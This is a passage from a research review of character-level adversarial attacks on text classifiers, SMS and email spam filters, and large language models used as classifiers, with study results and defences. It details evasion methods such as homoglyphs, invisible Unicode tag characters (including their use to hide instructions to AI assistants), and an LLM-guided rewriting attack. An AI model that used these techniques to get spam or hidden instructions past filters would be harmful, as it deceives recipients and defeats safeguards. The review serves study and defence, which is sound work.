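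They also attacked four other models, including two chat models with 7 billion parameters. They asked Llama 2-Chat whether a review was positive or negative and compared the probabilities of the possible answers. Because large models are slow to query, they used Charmer-Fast and searched only within the ten tokens that mattered most.

| Model | Charmer-Fast: success | Edit distance | Time | DeepWordBug: success |
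|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 100.0% | 1.74 | 0.34 | 81.4% |
| RoBERTa | 99.4% | 2.29 | 0.47 | 84.3% |
| ALBERT | 99.9% | 1.62 | 0.38 | 84.8% |
| Llama 2-Chat | 95.5% | 2.55 | 1.47 | 50.8% |
| Vicuna | 91.9% | 2.47 | 1.66 | 30.7% |

DeepWordBug did much worse against the two chat models, both from 2023, whereas Charmer-Fast lost only a few points. Most typos apparently harm these models less, but a search can still find the ones that change their predictions.

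The edits Charmer finds are specific to the model it queries. In tests of transfer among BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, its best success rate was 55%, on a task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another. On AG's News, no transfer attack exceeded 10%. TextFooler's altered texts transferred about as poorly. As with TextBugger, part of the reason is probably that the search stops as soon as the label changes.

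### Misspellings or synonyms?

By the time Charmer appeared, much of the research had moved from misspellings to attacks that replace whole words, such as TextFooler and TextGrad. Spelling correctors seemed to stop character-level attacks, but they have nothing to flag when one correctly spelled word replaces another. The gradients that help attackers choose words are also hard to use for letters.

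Abad Rocamora and colleagues dispute that character attacks are easy to stop. They argue that the correctors looked strong because researchers had tested them only against attacks that followed strict rules about which letters to change. They also object that replacing words often changes a text's meaning, as TextGrad did in more than half of the texts it altered.

Their paper prints every attack's version of the first three correctly classified sentences in the SST test data, so the examples aren't hand-picked. The table shows two of these sentences. BERT's label changed in every case.

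| Attack | "a charming and often affecting journey" | "unflinchingly bleak and desperate" |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | a cutie and often afflicts journey | unflinchingly eerie and desperate |
| BAE-R | a dark and often winding journey | unflinchingly happy and desperate |
| TextGrad | a dangerous and often affecting travelling | unflinchingly dark and desperate |
| Charmer | a %harming and often affecting journey | unflinchingly ableak and desperate |

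BAE-R's replacements hardly count as successful attacks, because a "dark" journey isn't a charming one and "happy" is close to the opposite of "bleak". But "dark" and "eerie" are fair substitutes for "bleak", and BERT misclassified them as positive. Word replacement can therefore expose real errors if someone checks the replacements.

Ebrahimi and colleagues had already tested stricter limits by adapting HotFlip to replace whole words in SST sentences. They accepted a replacement only if the two words had very similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and they excluded common function words and other forms of the same word. With one or two replacements, they could change the label of only 41 sentences, 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly, whereas TextFooler reached 95% because its limits were looser.

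Character edits can change the meaning too. In another printed example, Charmer turned "not able to be searched" into "Got able to be searched", which removes the negation. Its altered texts also look odd, and GPT-2, an older language model, assigned them lower probabilities than texts altered by TextGrad or BAE-R. Abad Rocamora and colleagues reply that this measure can favour edits that reverse the meaning, since GPT-2 scores "This film is bad" as a far more natural variant of "This film is good" than "This film is goodd". Their objection is fair, but their own evidence that Charmer preserves meaning consists of edit distances, similarity scores and examples, without a test on readers.

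The objection about meaning matters most for film reviews, where replacing one adjective can reverse the correct label. It matters less for spam, because a loan advertisement with a few words replaced is still a loan advertisement, and the sender doesn't care if the meaning shifts slightly. Well-chosen synonyms might even suit a spammer better, since they don't make the message look like a scam.

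Word replacement also has an advantage when a classifier returns only a label, because Charmer needs scores to rank its edits. *OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) handles this case by running three attacks in turn on the same text, so a later one can succeed where an earlier one failed.

### Cheaper and wider searches

Charmer has to test every position in a text, which makes it slow for long texts and for training, where an attack must process many sentences at once. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, replaced the full scan with random sampling. Their method tries a space in 50 random positions, picks the most harmful one, and tries 50 random characters there. Each edit therefore takes 100 tests, however long the text is. The method processed a batch of 128 sentences in 3.2 seconds. Charmer took 15.2 seconds with one position on its shortlist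 and 118.2 seconds with 20. They built the method for training the text part of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and added a rule against edits that create new English words.

*SEEM* (2025) searches more widely. It replaces words first, then uses beam search on their letters so it isn't stuck with a first edit that prevents a better combination. It targets software that selects tools for a language model.

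In their tests of decision models, Lan and colleagues compared Charmer with seven other methods of altering text, including DeepWordBug and TextFooler. Charmer had the highest success rate in all four groups of tasks where they ran every method, both before and after they checked that the correct label still applied. It also needed the most queries, and they left it out of some of the other tests because of its computing time.

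## Attacks on spam filters in use

In most of the attacks described so far, researchers ran the model on their own computer and could query it as often as they liked. A spam filter in use may run on a phone or on a company's servers. The sender often can't see how the filter classified a message, and the filter checks more than the message's wording.

A text message may pass through several filters. The phone network's firewall checks the message's route, whether the sender's identity is forged, and how many similar messages are arriving. Some operators also analyse the wording. An app on the recipient's phone may then sort the message again. Salman and colleagues wanted to measure only how the filters responded to wording, so they sent their test messages from a newly registered SIM card with no history and checked by hand that each one arrived.

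### How much ordinary spam gets through

The researchers tested three messaging apps in their default settings: Mezo on an Android phone, and SMS Shield and VeroSMS on an iPhone. They found no online service built for text messages, so they used three that screen email or general text (OOPSpam, Spam Hunter and Plino). They also downloaded 33 SMS spam models from Hugging Face, a site where people share models, and got 11 to run. The test set had 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, drawn from a collection covering 2012 to 2024.

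| System | Kind | Spam caught | Legitimate messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mezo | App | 92.0% | 4.1% |
| VeroSMS | App | 76.4% | 13.0% |
| SMS Shield | App | 72.6% | 7.9% |
| Plino | Online service | 83.4% | 65.0% |
| OOPSpam | Online service | 31.3% | 0.5% |
| Spam Hunter | Online service | 14.6% | 7.9% |
| Most accurate model | Downloaded | 90.6% | 0.6% |
| Ten other models | Downloaded | 26.7% to 89.9% | 0.1% to 18.8% |

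(The apps and services may have received a slightly different set from the models, since their accuracy figures imply that about 49% and 52% of the messages were spam.)

Every system missed more than 5% of the spam, the benchmark Salman and colleagues used. The errors on legitimate messages are more serious than they appear in the table, because spam seldom makes up half of a real inbox. If one message in five were spam, about 40% of the messages VeroSMS flagged would be legitimate, as would about three quarters of those Plino flagged. Such filters can't be made much stricter to catch altered spam without flagging too many legitimate messages.

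Promotions made up more than half of the missed spam that the researchers examined for the downloaded models, and 36% to 44% for the apps. The apps also missed fake password resets that avoided the usual spam words, but flagged ordinary people's casual messages that contained "free" or "offer". A sender can therefore get past some of these filters by wording a message plainly, without altering any characters.

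### The same spam with altered characters

Salman and colleagues altered 300 spam messages from the test set. When making visible edits, they followed the one-character limit on common spam keywords and did not change links or contact details. For invisible characters and homoglyphs, they report only the requirement that the message look the same, so those attacks may have changed more of the text.

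The table shows the share of spam each app caught. Of the downloaded models, it includes only the seven with accuracy above 80% on the full test set.

| Change to the message | Mezo | SMS Shield | VeroSMS | Seven models: median | Seven models: range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.6% | 78.5% | 79.3% | 94.1% | 78.3% to 99.7% |
| Insert a space | 47.3% | 51.4% | 54.8% | 58.7% | 51.0% to 81.1% |
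| Insert a letter | 62.7% | 66.7% | 68.4% | 74.0% | 56.6% to 89.0% |
| Delete a letter | 59.4% | 60.4% | 58.3% | 91.6% | 70.9% to 95.4% |
| Swap two letters | 64.7% | 63.2% | 69.7% | 70.2% | 55.9% to 80.4% |
| Visible look-alike ("0" for "o") | 66.2% | 69.8% | 70.4% | 66.8% | 58.9% to 87.2% |
| Replace a word | 72.5% | 68.6% | 72.2% | 72.4% | 52.0% to 85.2% |
| Invisible characters | 42.6% | 45.2% | 46.3% | 80.6% | 17.6% to 91.3% |
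| Homoglyphs | 41.2% | 42.7% | 40.4% | 33.2% | 17.6% to 70.9% |

Of the apps, Mezo performed best on unaltered spam, but its performance dropped the most when the spam was altered. It caught fewer than half as many messages when they contained homoglyphs. Inserting a space, which readers can see, hurt its performance nearly as much as inserting an invisible character.

Deleting a letter made little difference to most of the models, but it lowered each app's spam detection rate by 18 to 30 percentage points. Invisible characters also did more harm to the apps than to most of the models. Some tokenizers delete these characters, but RoBERTa's keeps them, and a version of RoBERTa had the largest loss among the models, from 99.7% to 17.6%. The apps' results suggest that their software doesn't delete the characters either, though nobody outside the companies can confirm this.

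One small BERT model instead caught more spam when the messages were misspelled. Its detection rate rose from 78.3% on unaltered spam to between 80% and 89% after each of the six visible attacks. An attack that queried this model would have rejected edits that raised its spam score, so the edits were evidently not tuned to it. They can hardly have been tuned to the apps either, because someone had to read each verdict off a phone and type it into a spreadsheet. The alterations mostly followed a fixed recipe, and a search for more effective ones would presumably have let more spam past the apps.

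Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. The RoBERTa model caught 99.7% of the spam chosen for the attacks but only 68.2% of the spam in the full test set, a gap far too wide to be chance in a random sample of 300. The paper also reports percentages, such as 99.74%, that are impossible with 300 messages, though a set of 392 would fit. The apps' detection rates before the attacks were within six percentage points of their rates on the full set, so their losses look more reliable than the models' losses.

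Salman and colleagues write that all the systems they tested were vulnerable, but their tables of attack results cover only the models and the apps, not the three online services. They told the developers of the apps and services about the findings six months before publication and received no reply.

### Which characters survive delivery

Any program that handles a message on its way to the recipient could remove an unusual character. To test this, Salman and colleagues sent ten messages for each kind of invisible edit from a Samsung phone to another Samsung and to an iPhone. They used both SMS and RCS, the newer standard that sends messages over the internet.

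Invisible characters and homoglyphs arrived intact on both phones and displayed correctly. The messaging app on the sender's phone corrupted direction controls while the message was being composed, so someone who sends texts this way cannot use that attack, which worked well in *Bad Characters*. Salman and colleagues left it out of their account of real threats.

Their results for the apps still include reordered messages, of which the apps caught only 32% to 37%. If the control characters were damaged before sending, these low rates are a poor measure of how dangerous the attack is, because the apps probably received scrambled text and a person would have seen scrambled text too.

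The delivery test used one SIM card in one country. Other operators, or the companies that pass messages between them, may convert or remove characters.

### Preset edits that barely moved a filter

In a smaller experiment with quite different results, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (*Evasion Attacks*, 2026) trained DistilBERT on a public collection of 5,574 text messages. On 558 messages held out for testing, it was 98.75% accurate and caught 66 of the 71 spam messages. They then altered a few spam messages in a fixed sequence, first replacing some letters with digits, as in "netw0rk cust0mer", then adding spaces, and finally appending a harmless phrase such as "Thanks for your time."

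In the examples the researchers show, obfuscation never made the model reclassify a spam message as legitimate, and most of the spam probabilities hardly changed. The model had missed one spam message, but its spam probability rose from near 0 to nearly 1 when digits replaced letters. When the researchers cleaned up the text before classification, the model missed that message again.

The changes were weak because they were made without knowing which words mattered to the filter. The message with "netw0rk cust0mer" still began with "WINNER!!" and told the reader to claim a prize with a code. Another message contained "URG3NT!" but still said that the reader had won a free membership. A search that queried the model would have identified which of these words kept the spam score high and altered them until the label changed. Even a list of suspicious words taken from another filter was enough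 to mislead DistilBERT in tests by Hotoğlu and colleagues.

Salman's keyword list is another such shortcut. It needs no queries, but it directs the edits to words common in spam. Two of the downloaded models were also versions of DistilBERT, and visible look-alike characters lowered their detection rates from 97.7% to 75.3% and from 92.9% to 62.2%.

Those results are closer to Hummel's than they seem. Even if one altered message in four got past a filter, all five messages in a trial would be blocked about a quarter of the time. Five messages are therefore too few to distinguish a robust filter from one that lets through a quarter of altered messages.

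Hummel and colleagues also attacked a network that recognises handwritten digits and lowered its accuracy from 98.6% to 0.4%. They conclude that vulnerability depends strongly on whether the input is an image or a text. But the attack on images used the network's gradients, while the edits to the texts followed a script, so the difference in results could come from the kind of input, the strength of the attack, or both.

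### An invisible character in "funding"

The best-documented recent case outside the laboratory was found by a rule that Microsoft had written to detect emails containing hidden instructions to an AI assistant. Attackers can hide such instructions by writing them in Unicode tag characters, a largely disused set that contains an invisible copy of each ordinary letter, digit and punctuation mark. Kochavi and Wolstencroft (2026) report in *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* that the rule turned up a large number of advertisements for business loans.

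The first version of the rule flagged any tag character, so it repeatedly caught legitimate mail containing the flag emojis of England, Scotland or Wales, which are made from tag characters in Unicode. After the researchers excluded the flags, few matches remained, and most of those came from security software or from people testing the technique. The rule matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day.

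The senders of the new messages put a single invisible character, the tag version of a space, inside words such as "funding", so the stored text was "fun", then the tag character, then "ding". Recipients saw the normal word, but a plain search for "funding" would miss it. The messages contained no hidden instructions.

About 150 sender domains with names made up of words like "capital", "boost" and "loan" accounted for most of the volume. In the first weeks they sent between 1 and 2.37 million matching messages on weekdays and almost none at weekends, a pattern typical of scheduled bulk mail. By late March the weekday volume had dropped by roughly 80%, and after 15 May there was very little.

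Microsoft counted millions of emails that matched its rule, whether or not they reached an inbox, so the count doesn't show that the trick worked. Parts of Microsoft's filter that didn't depend on the tag character flagged over 99% of these messages, using the reputation of senders and links, checks for forged senders, and models that classify the content. The filter can also take a picture of a message and extract the visible words, which the invisible character does not affect.

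One per cent of 1.3 million messages is still 13,000, and Microsoft does not report how many of those reached anyone. The figure also comes from Microsoft's description of its own product, and other filters may depend more on matching words. A direct test would be to send the same advertisement with and without the character and compare how many copies arrive.

The marketing company ActiveCampaign, whose platform had relayed the mail, ran a similar test on its own system. It told Microsoft that its content checks reached the same verdict with and without invisible characters and that they treated heavy use of such characters as suspicious. Both verdicts could still be wrong, since the platform had sent the campaign's mail in enormous quantities.

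The same senders had been active months before February without the tag characters, and they continued after dropping them. Their decision to drop the characters is only weak evidence that the characters did not greatly increase replies at first, because the senders may have dropped them once filters began to detect them, or for a reason unrelated to filters.

### How often senders alter characters

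Counts from real mail suggest that fine changes to characters are rare compared with cruder methods. Dalmiere, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics*, inspected the source code of 386 phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving away passwords or money. French users had reported them in 2024. The researchers looked for ten techniques, including these:

| Technique | Emails |
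|---|---|
| Put the message in a picture | 181 |
| Encode text in Base64, a standard way of writing data as plain characters | 120 |
| Use malformed HTML | 111 |
| Add long invisible strings of random characters | 58 |
| Split words with invisible HTML tags | 16 |
| Use look-alike letters | 1 |

HTML tags can split a word without changing what the reader sees, much as a zero-width space does. For example, a tag can divide "Bitcoin" after its third letter. Only 4% of the emails used this method, and just one used homoglyphs, the most damaging attack in the SMS study. Ordinary misspellings were not among the ten techniques. A picture hides the whole message from a program that reads only text, so a sender who uses one has little need to disguise individual words.

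Dalmiere and colleagues also ran the emails through SpamAssassin. In a statistical model that allowed for the other techniques, malformed HTML was associated with a score about 2.2 points higher on average, Base64 with a score about 1.9 points lower, and text in pictures with a score about 0.6 points lower. For split words and homoglyphs, the numbers were too small to give a clear result.

These proportions may not hold elsewhere or for long. People report mail they have seen, so such a collection would seldom include a trick that filters reliably catch. A single sender can also change the proportions suddenly, as happened with the loan advertisements in February 2026.

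Reports of text messages suggest another reason why misspellings may be uncommon. Mobile users in Britain can forward suspicious texts to 7726, which spells "SPAM" on a keypad. In *An Overview of 7726 User Reports*, Agarwal, Suarez-Tangil and Vasek (2025) analysed 1.2 million reports that one operator received over four months in 2024. Every reported message had got past the operator's filters. The researchers used a language model and a check of the links to identify 213,659 scams among 530,555 different texts.

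The largest group was about 35,000 "wrong number" messages, in which a stranger sends a friendly greeting and hopes for a reply. These messages contain no words like "refinance" or "prize" for the sender to misspell. The scam comes later in the conversation, after the first message has passed the filter.

Graham had predicted something similar in 2003. He thought that rewriting spam in ordinary language was the only way likely to beat a filter like his, and that few spammers would take the trouble. Their software could misspell words but not rephrase a message, because "It would take AI to do that." Programs that can rephrase messages are now widely available.

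### Links, senders and user reports

A spammer can misspell almost any word in a message, but the links still have to work. Graham found links in about 95% of his spam and considered them the hardest part for a spammer to change. Many filters check links separately from the text. Google says its Messages app uses a model on the phone to look for known spam patterns in the text, and sends any links to Google to check whether they are malicious. Typos in the text can affect only the first check.

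Senders have responded by leaving the link out. Agarwal and colleagues found no link in 78% of the scam texts they identified. The true share may be lower, because they could not classify another 123,428 texts with links. If all of those were scams, the share would be about half. They suggest that operators may have become better at blocking links, or that scammers are moving towards calls and conversations.

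The loan advertisements contained links, but the marketing platform replaced each one with its own address to count clicks. A filter that looked up the address would have found a domain that many legitimate companies use. The mail also came from the platform's servers, which had a good reputation. The platform's reputation probably did more to get the campaign past filters than the obfuscating character in "funding", though nobody has measured either effect.

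Reputation takes time to form, so it is less useful against senders who can easily replace their phone numbers. Agarwal and colleagues found that half of the numbers used for scams were still active 48 days later. In Britain, people can buy a SIM card without identifying themselves. A spammer with a new card starts in much the same position as Salman and colleagues did with theirs, although a network may react once the card has sent thousands of similar messages.

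Some spam filters in use compute a fingerprint of each message to recognise further copies. Altered spelling might help a sender evade them, because copies with different spellings can have different fingerprints. None of the classifier experiments measure this effect. Dalmiere and colleagues cite earlier research in which look-alike letters got messages past fingerprint checks at large webmail companies.

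### Few chances to search

Attacks like Charmer would be awkward to run through a phone. A single edit could require sending more than a thousand text messages and checking the result of each on the screen. The spam folder would show only whether a message was marked as spam, not how close it came to the threshold.

Even when a service returns a score, the score may be too coarse to show an attacker that an edit helped. Suppose a service multiplied its spam probability by six and rounded to a whole number, which would give a scale like OOPSpam's. An edit that lowered the probability from 0.88 to 0.80 would leave the score at 5. OOPSpam and the other services also limit how fast a customer can submit texts.

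These obstacles slow a search but do not rule it out. Some of the attacks in *Bad Characters* worked with enough queries even when the attacker saw only the classifier's labels. An attacker can also practise on a downloaded model and hope that the altered text also fools the target filter, or use a keyword list, as Salman and colleagues did. The target may change in the meantime, since operators update their rules using reports sent to 7726.

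### When the alteration gives the message away

A filter can use obfuscation as evidence of spam because it rarely appears in honest mail. In Graham's filter, the letter "S" alone in a subject line had a spam probability of 0.9427, because spammers wrote "S E X" and his correspondents had no reason to break up words. Tag characters are even rarer in honest mail, where they have almost no use outside the three flags, and Kochavi and Wolstencroft recommend treating them as a strong warning sign. Microsoft noticed the loan advertisements because of the tag characters meant to hide them.

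A filter that deletes invisible characters restores a word such as "funding", but it loses the evidence of tampering unless it also records that the characters were there. The three phone apps appear to have neither restored the words nor recorded the tampering, since they caught only 40% to 46% of the messages with invisible characters or homoglyphs.

Visible misspellings are weaker evidence, since honest people make them too, and VeroSMS was already flagging 13% of legitimate messages.

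## Large language models as spam and sentiment classifiers

The downloaded spam filters that Salman and colleagues tested were small models trained for one task. A large language model learns from far more text, including many typos and deliberate misspellings, and can label messages without further training. The user writes an instruction, called a prompt, and the model outputs a label. Researchers call this zero-shot use if the prompt contains no labelled examples and few-shot use if it contains some. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on labelled messages.

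### Spam messages with fixed edits

*SpaLLM-Guard* (Salman and Basta, 2025), an earlier study from the same group, applied the same kinds of edit to spam text messages and tested six language models from 2023 and 2024 on them. Each model received a zero-shot prompt to act as an SMS spam classifier and answer only "Spam" or "Ham" (a legitimate message).

| Model | Legitimate messages flagged | Spam caught: unaltered | Five visible character edits | Invisible characters | Homoglyphs |
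|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.2% | 98.7% | 98.7% to 99.7% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| DeepSeek V2 | 0.8% | 89.3% | 91.5% to 94.9% | 81.6% | 90.5% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 16.8% | 95.9% | 98.9% to 99.5% | 98.2% | 96.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 36.6% | 94.9% | 96.9% | 97.0% | 94.9% |
| Llama 2, 13B | 47.6% | 94.9% | 96.4% to 98.2% | 96.4% | 96.9% |
| Llama 2, 70B | 52.6% | 96.9% | 96.9% to 98.5% | 98.5% | 94.9% |

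GPT-4 caught nearly all the spam in every version and rarely flagged a legitimate message. Mistral and the two Llama 2 models also had high spam detection rates, but these are much weaker evidence that they can handle obfuscation. They flagged 37% to 53% of legitimate messages, and a model that flags so many messages will catch most spam however it is spelled.

Most detection rates rose after the edits. DeepSeek, for example, caught 94.9% of the spam with inserted letters, compared with 89.3% of the originals. Perhaps the misspellings themselves looked like signs of spam, as "V1agra" did to Graham's filter. If so, the models might also flag legitimate messages with typos, but Salman and Basta altered only spam. The only clear drop was in DeepSeek's detection of spam with invisible characters, which fell to 81.6%. Salman and Basta suggest that DeepSeek's training data contained too few such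 characters, but did not test this.

The altered spam was also unusually easy to recognise. GPT-4 caught 98.7% of it before any edits, but only 85.7% of the 5,000 spam messages in the full test set, a difference too large to be due to chance. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about spam that a model only just recognises, where a small edit is most likely to change the classification.

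GPT-4's spam detection depended far more on the prompt than on the edits. The model caught 74.9% of ordinary spam when the prompt included randomly chosen examples, and 96.1% when the prompt told it to reason in steps. One step was to correct typing mistakes, which might help with altered spam, but Salman and Basta tested prompted models on edited text using only the zero-shot prompt.

### How much of the advantage comes from size?

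After fine-tuning on ordinary messages from the same collection, Mixtral flagged only 1% of legitimate messages, so its detection rates under attack can't be due to flagging everything. Salman and colleagues later trained smaller classifiers on unaltered messages from a nearly identical collection. The table shows the share of spam each classifier caught.

| Change to the message | Mixtral | BERT | fastText | LSTM |
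|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 99.0% | 96.9% | 93.9% |
| Insert a space | 100% | 94.1% | 76.3% | 49.7% |
| Insert a letter | 100% | 96.9% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| Delete a letter | 100% | 95.2% | 72.7% | 73.7% |
| Swap two letters | 100% | 95.9% | 73.5% | 76.8% |
| Visible look-alike | 98.9% | 96.4% | 70.9% | 75.5% |
| Invisible characters | 97.7% | 94.9% | 33.4% | 72.2% |
| Homoglyphs | 97.4% | 41.3% | 33.4% | 72.4% |

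BERT lost at most five points to any edit except homoglyphs. Most of the downloaded BERT-type models lost far more to visible edits, so part of the apparent advantage of large models probably comes from suitable training messages. Homoglyphs are the exception, with a gap of 56 points between Mixtral and BERT. (The two studies may have split the collection differently, so small differences between the columns mean little.)

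### ChatGPT on product and film reviews

In *Stability Analysis of ChatGPT-based Sentiment Analysis in AI Quality Assurance*, Ouyang, MaungMaung and colleagues (2024) asked a 2023 version of ChatGPT to classify Amazon product reviews and sentences from SST as positive, negative or neutral. They altered one word at a time. The table gives ChatGPT's accuracy.

| Alteration | Amazon | SST |
|---|---|---|
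| None | 89.4% | 80.6% |
| Replace a word with one that sounds alike | 84.5% | 74.2% |
| Typo | 76.4% | 61.3% |
| Homoglyphs | 65.4% | 74.2% |
| Synonym | 57.8% | 38.7% |

On Amazon reviews, homoglyphs were a stronger attack than typos and a weaker one than synonyms. Ouyang and colleagues give this ranking as their conclusion, but on SST the typos did more harm than the homoglyphs. The Amazon result may partly reflect the size of the edit, since the homoglyph attack replaced every letter of a word that VADER rated as important, while a typo changed one letter or swapped two.

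The SST results are also much less reliable than they look. The paper lists 1,101 test sentences, yet every SST accuracy is a multiple of 1/31, so the test seems to have used about 31 sentences. The accuracy gap between typos and homoglyphs would then amount to four sentences.

ChatGPT's answers also varied when the text was not edited. Ouyang and colleagues got different responses to the same input on two devices at the same time, and between June and December 2023 the system became worse at recognising neutral reviews. They report no second run on the unaltered reviews, so it is unclear how many labels would have changed without the edits. They call the system robust, which seems too favourable given its 24-point fall on the Amazon reviews.

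### Accidental errors and chosen edits

Other studies of random noise suggest that large models tolerate it well when they only have to choose a label. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) tested the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo model families. At a typo rate of 10%, Qwen's performance hardly changed when judging whether one sentence follows from another. Its accuracy on mathematics fell more, from about 40% on clean text to about 27% at a typo rate of 70%.

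In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o, Claude 4 and Grok 3 labelled five emails that contained stray characters such as "Â". Across several prompts, 42 of the 45 answers were correct. But old email software had inserted those characters by accident, and the sample contained no deliberate homoglyphs.

None of this noise was aimed at the model's weak points. The edits in *SpaLLM-Guard* evidently weren't either, since most of them made spam easier to catch. Attacks that query the model have been much more successful. Examples include Charmer on two chat models from 2023, TextBugger on a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 in 2025, and a combination of attacks on the decision model Jev in 2026. TextBugger and that combination could also replace whole words, so only the Charmer result shows the effect of character changes alone.

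*From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) compared fixed and guided attacks on spam classifiers. It tested GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, both from 2024, with zero-shot prompts on two sets of spam. PromptAttack, an existing attack, uses a language model that follows standard instructions to add typos or random characters, use synonyms, or paraphrase. PromptAttack succeeded on 1% of one set against GPT-4o and failed completely in the other three tests.

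Their own attack uses only the target's labels to guide each new attempt. One language model explains why the target classified the message as spam, others use the explanation to rewrite it, and the process repeats for up to eight rounds. The attack got 47% to 52% of the spam past GPT-4o and 61% to 64% past Llama 3.

The guided attack could reword an entire message, so these figures don't measure how well a guided search for typos would work. Some of the successes may have been useless to a spammer. A language model judged whether each new message was similar enough to the original. In a simpler version of the attack, Llama 3 was the judge, and it approved many texts that contained only fragments of the original.

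### Which explanations have researchers tested?

A large model may tolerate misspellings because its training text contained many of them. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025), a study of how language models process scrambled words, cites earlier work in which training on noisy text reduced the damage from noise. It also cites comparisons in which GPT-4 tolerated misspellings nearly as well as humans. These results are consistent with the explanation, but they don't establish that noisy training text made GPT-4 tolerant.

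Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026), in *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, fine-tuned five small models to classify Arabic tweets as positive or negative. They then altered the tweets by adding diacritics (the small marks for vowels that everyday Arabic usually omits), replacing letters with look-alikes, or changing spellings to match another dialect's pronunciation.

| Model | No attack | Diacritics | Look-alike letters | Dialect spellings |
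|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARBERT | 99% | 94% | 86% | 97% |
| XLM-T | 94% | 65% | 73% | 80% |
| mBERT | 87% | 45% | 48% | 65% |
| CaMeLBERT | 95% | 15% | 17% | 64% |
| AraBERT | 94% | 2% | 0% | 91% |

Accuracies of 0% and 2% are so far below chance that the program must have kept the altered versions that misled each model, and Alajmi and colleagues confirm that the character attacks produced separate examples for each model. The tweets used for fine-tuning contained no diacritics, which may explain why adding them lowered accuracy so much. Some added diacritics can also turn an Arabic word into a different one, and the study used only similarity scores to check whether the meaning had changed.

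Alajmi and colleagues suggest that MARBERT did well because its original training text included messy tweets in several dialects and scripts. XLM-T was also trained on tweets, and it came second on both diacritics and look-alike letters. That supports their explanation, but the models differ in other ways, and AraBERT, trained mainly on formal Arabic, beat XLM-T on dialect spellings. Training the same model with and without the noisy text would test the explanation directly.

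Paraphrasing the tweets, however, lowered MARBERT's accuracy from 99% to 14%. All five models scored below 30% on the same paraphrased tweets. Such uniformly poor results make it likely that the paraphrasing changed the sentiment of many tweets.

Context is another plausible explanation. The edits in *SpaLLM-Guard* left links and phone numbers intact, so a model could still recognise a message as spam without identifying every keyword. Ouyang and colleagues similarly explain why typos did less harm to the classification of Amazon reviews, which averaged 50 words, than of SST sentences, which averaged 19. But homoglyphs did more harm on the Amazon reviews, so their results don't settle whether context helps.

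Large models may also encode how words are spelled, which would let them recover the intended word from a misspelling. This is the best-tested explanation because of the experiments on Llama 2 and Gemma 2 described earlier. However, those experiments used single words, dictionary definitions and science questions, and did not measure how much recovering words helps in classifying spam or reviews.

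### Characters that the model has rarely seen

Many large models use tokenizers that split a character into bytes if it has no token of its own. An ordinary "7" is a single byte, but the mathematical bold "𝟕" takes four (F0 9D 9F 95 in hexadecimal). The model may therefore receive up to four tokens that have nothing in common with the token for "7". It can connect them with the digit only if its training text contained enough examples of that character used as a 7.

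*Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) provides some evidence that rare characters still cause trouble. The researchers wanted to alter exam questions so that language models would misread them. Popular models could identify many homoglyphs and replace them with the original character, but not all. Google's Gemini, for example, failed to identify one look-alike of "7" that people can read easily. The researchers tested this by asking the models about individual characters, so they didn't test whether splitting characters into bytes caused the failures. A model that fails to identify one character may also still correctly label a whole spam message containing it.

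### Why small models remain in use

A filter for a large mail or phone network may have to check many millions of messages a day. Mixtral uses about 13 billion parameters to process each token, while the standard version of BERT has 110 million in total, so Mixtral needs roughly a hundred times as much computation. Small models can also run on a phone, which avoids sending private messages to a server. An operator could save money by using a large model only for messages that a small model classifies with low confidence, but altered spam that the small model labels as legitimate with high confidence would never reach the large model.

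Small models are often as accurate as large ones on ordinary text. *Do BERT-Like Bidirectional Models Still Perform Better on Text Classification* (2025) found that fine-tuned BERT-like models were better than prompted large models at detecting implicit hate speech. The fine-tuned models also did very well on offensive Chinese text disguised with similar-sounding characters.

The BERT model that Salman and colleagues trained classified 99.3% of unaltered text messages correctly, compared with 98.6% for the fine-tuned Mixtral and 97.6% for GPT-4 with its best prompt. An operator who compared the three only on unaltered messages would choose BERT, but it missed more than half of the spam containing homoglyphs.

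## Defences and how much they recover

A defence can clean up a text before the classifier receives it, change the classifier's training, or change how the classifier represents words. The experiments differ in task and attack, so their results are easier to compare as the share of lost accuracy that a defence restores. If A is the accuracy without an attack, A* the accuracy under attack, and D the accuracy under attack with the defence in place, then

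recovery = (D − A*) / (A − A*)

How much a defence recovers depends heavily on whether it was running during the attack. In some experiments, researchers altered texts to fool the undefended classifier, then switched the defence on. In others, they searched for new edits with the defence already running, which is much harder to withstand.

### Cleaning up the characters

Amadeo (2023), in *Gmail's AI-powered spam detection is its biggest security upgrade in years*, describes an email from his spam folder that mixed several kinds of odd character. The subject line, "Check_Your_Account", used Unicode's mathematical bold letters. The body had "C0NGRATULATIONS" with a zero, "Jackpot" partly in small capitals with underlining, and dots or underscores in place of many spaces.

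No single clean-up step repairs all of this. The Unicode normalisation form NFKC turns the mathematical letters into plain ones but doesn't change the zero, the small capitals or the underscores. The Unicode Consortium's look-alike table replaces the zero with "O", but it also maps "1" and capital "I" to a small "l", so "CONGRATULATIONS" becomes "CONGRATULATlONS" and "$1,000" becomes "$l,OOO". This does less harm if the software converts the training texts the same way, because the classifier then learns the converted spellings.

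Deleting invisible characters takes little compute, but it damages text in languages like Persian. An attacker can respond by finding an invisible character missing from the deletion list, or by switching to an ordinary misspelling.

A filter can avoid such lists by rendering the message as an image and extracting the words from it, as Microsoft's email filter can. This handles invisible characters, homoglyphs and reordered text together, provided the image matches what the recipient sees. It takes more computation than a table and doesn't correct misspellings such as "refniance". Microsoft's 99% detection figure for the loan advertisements covers many checks, so it doesn't measure how much the images contributed.

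### Ten alterations from Facebook

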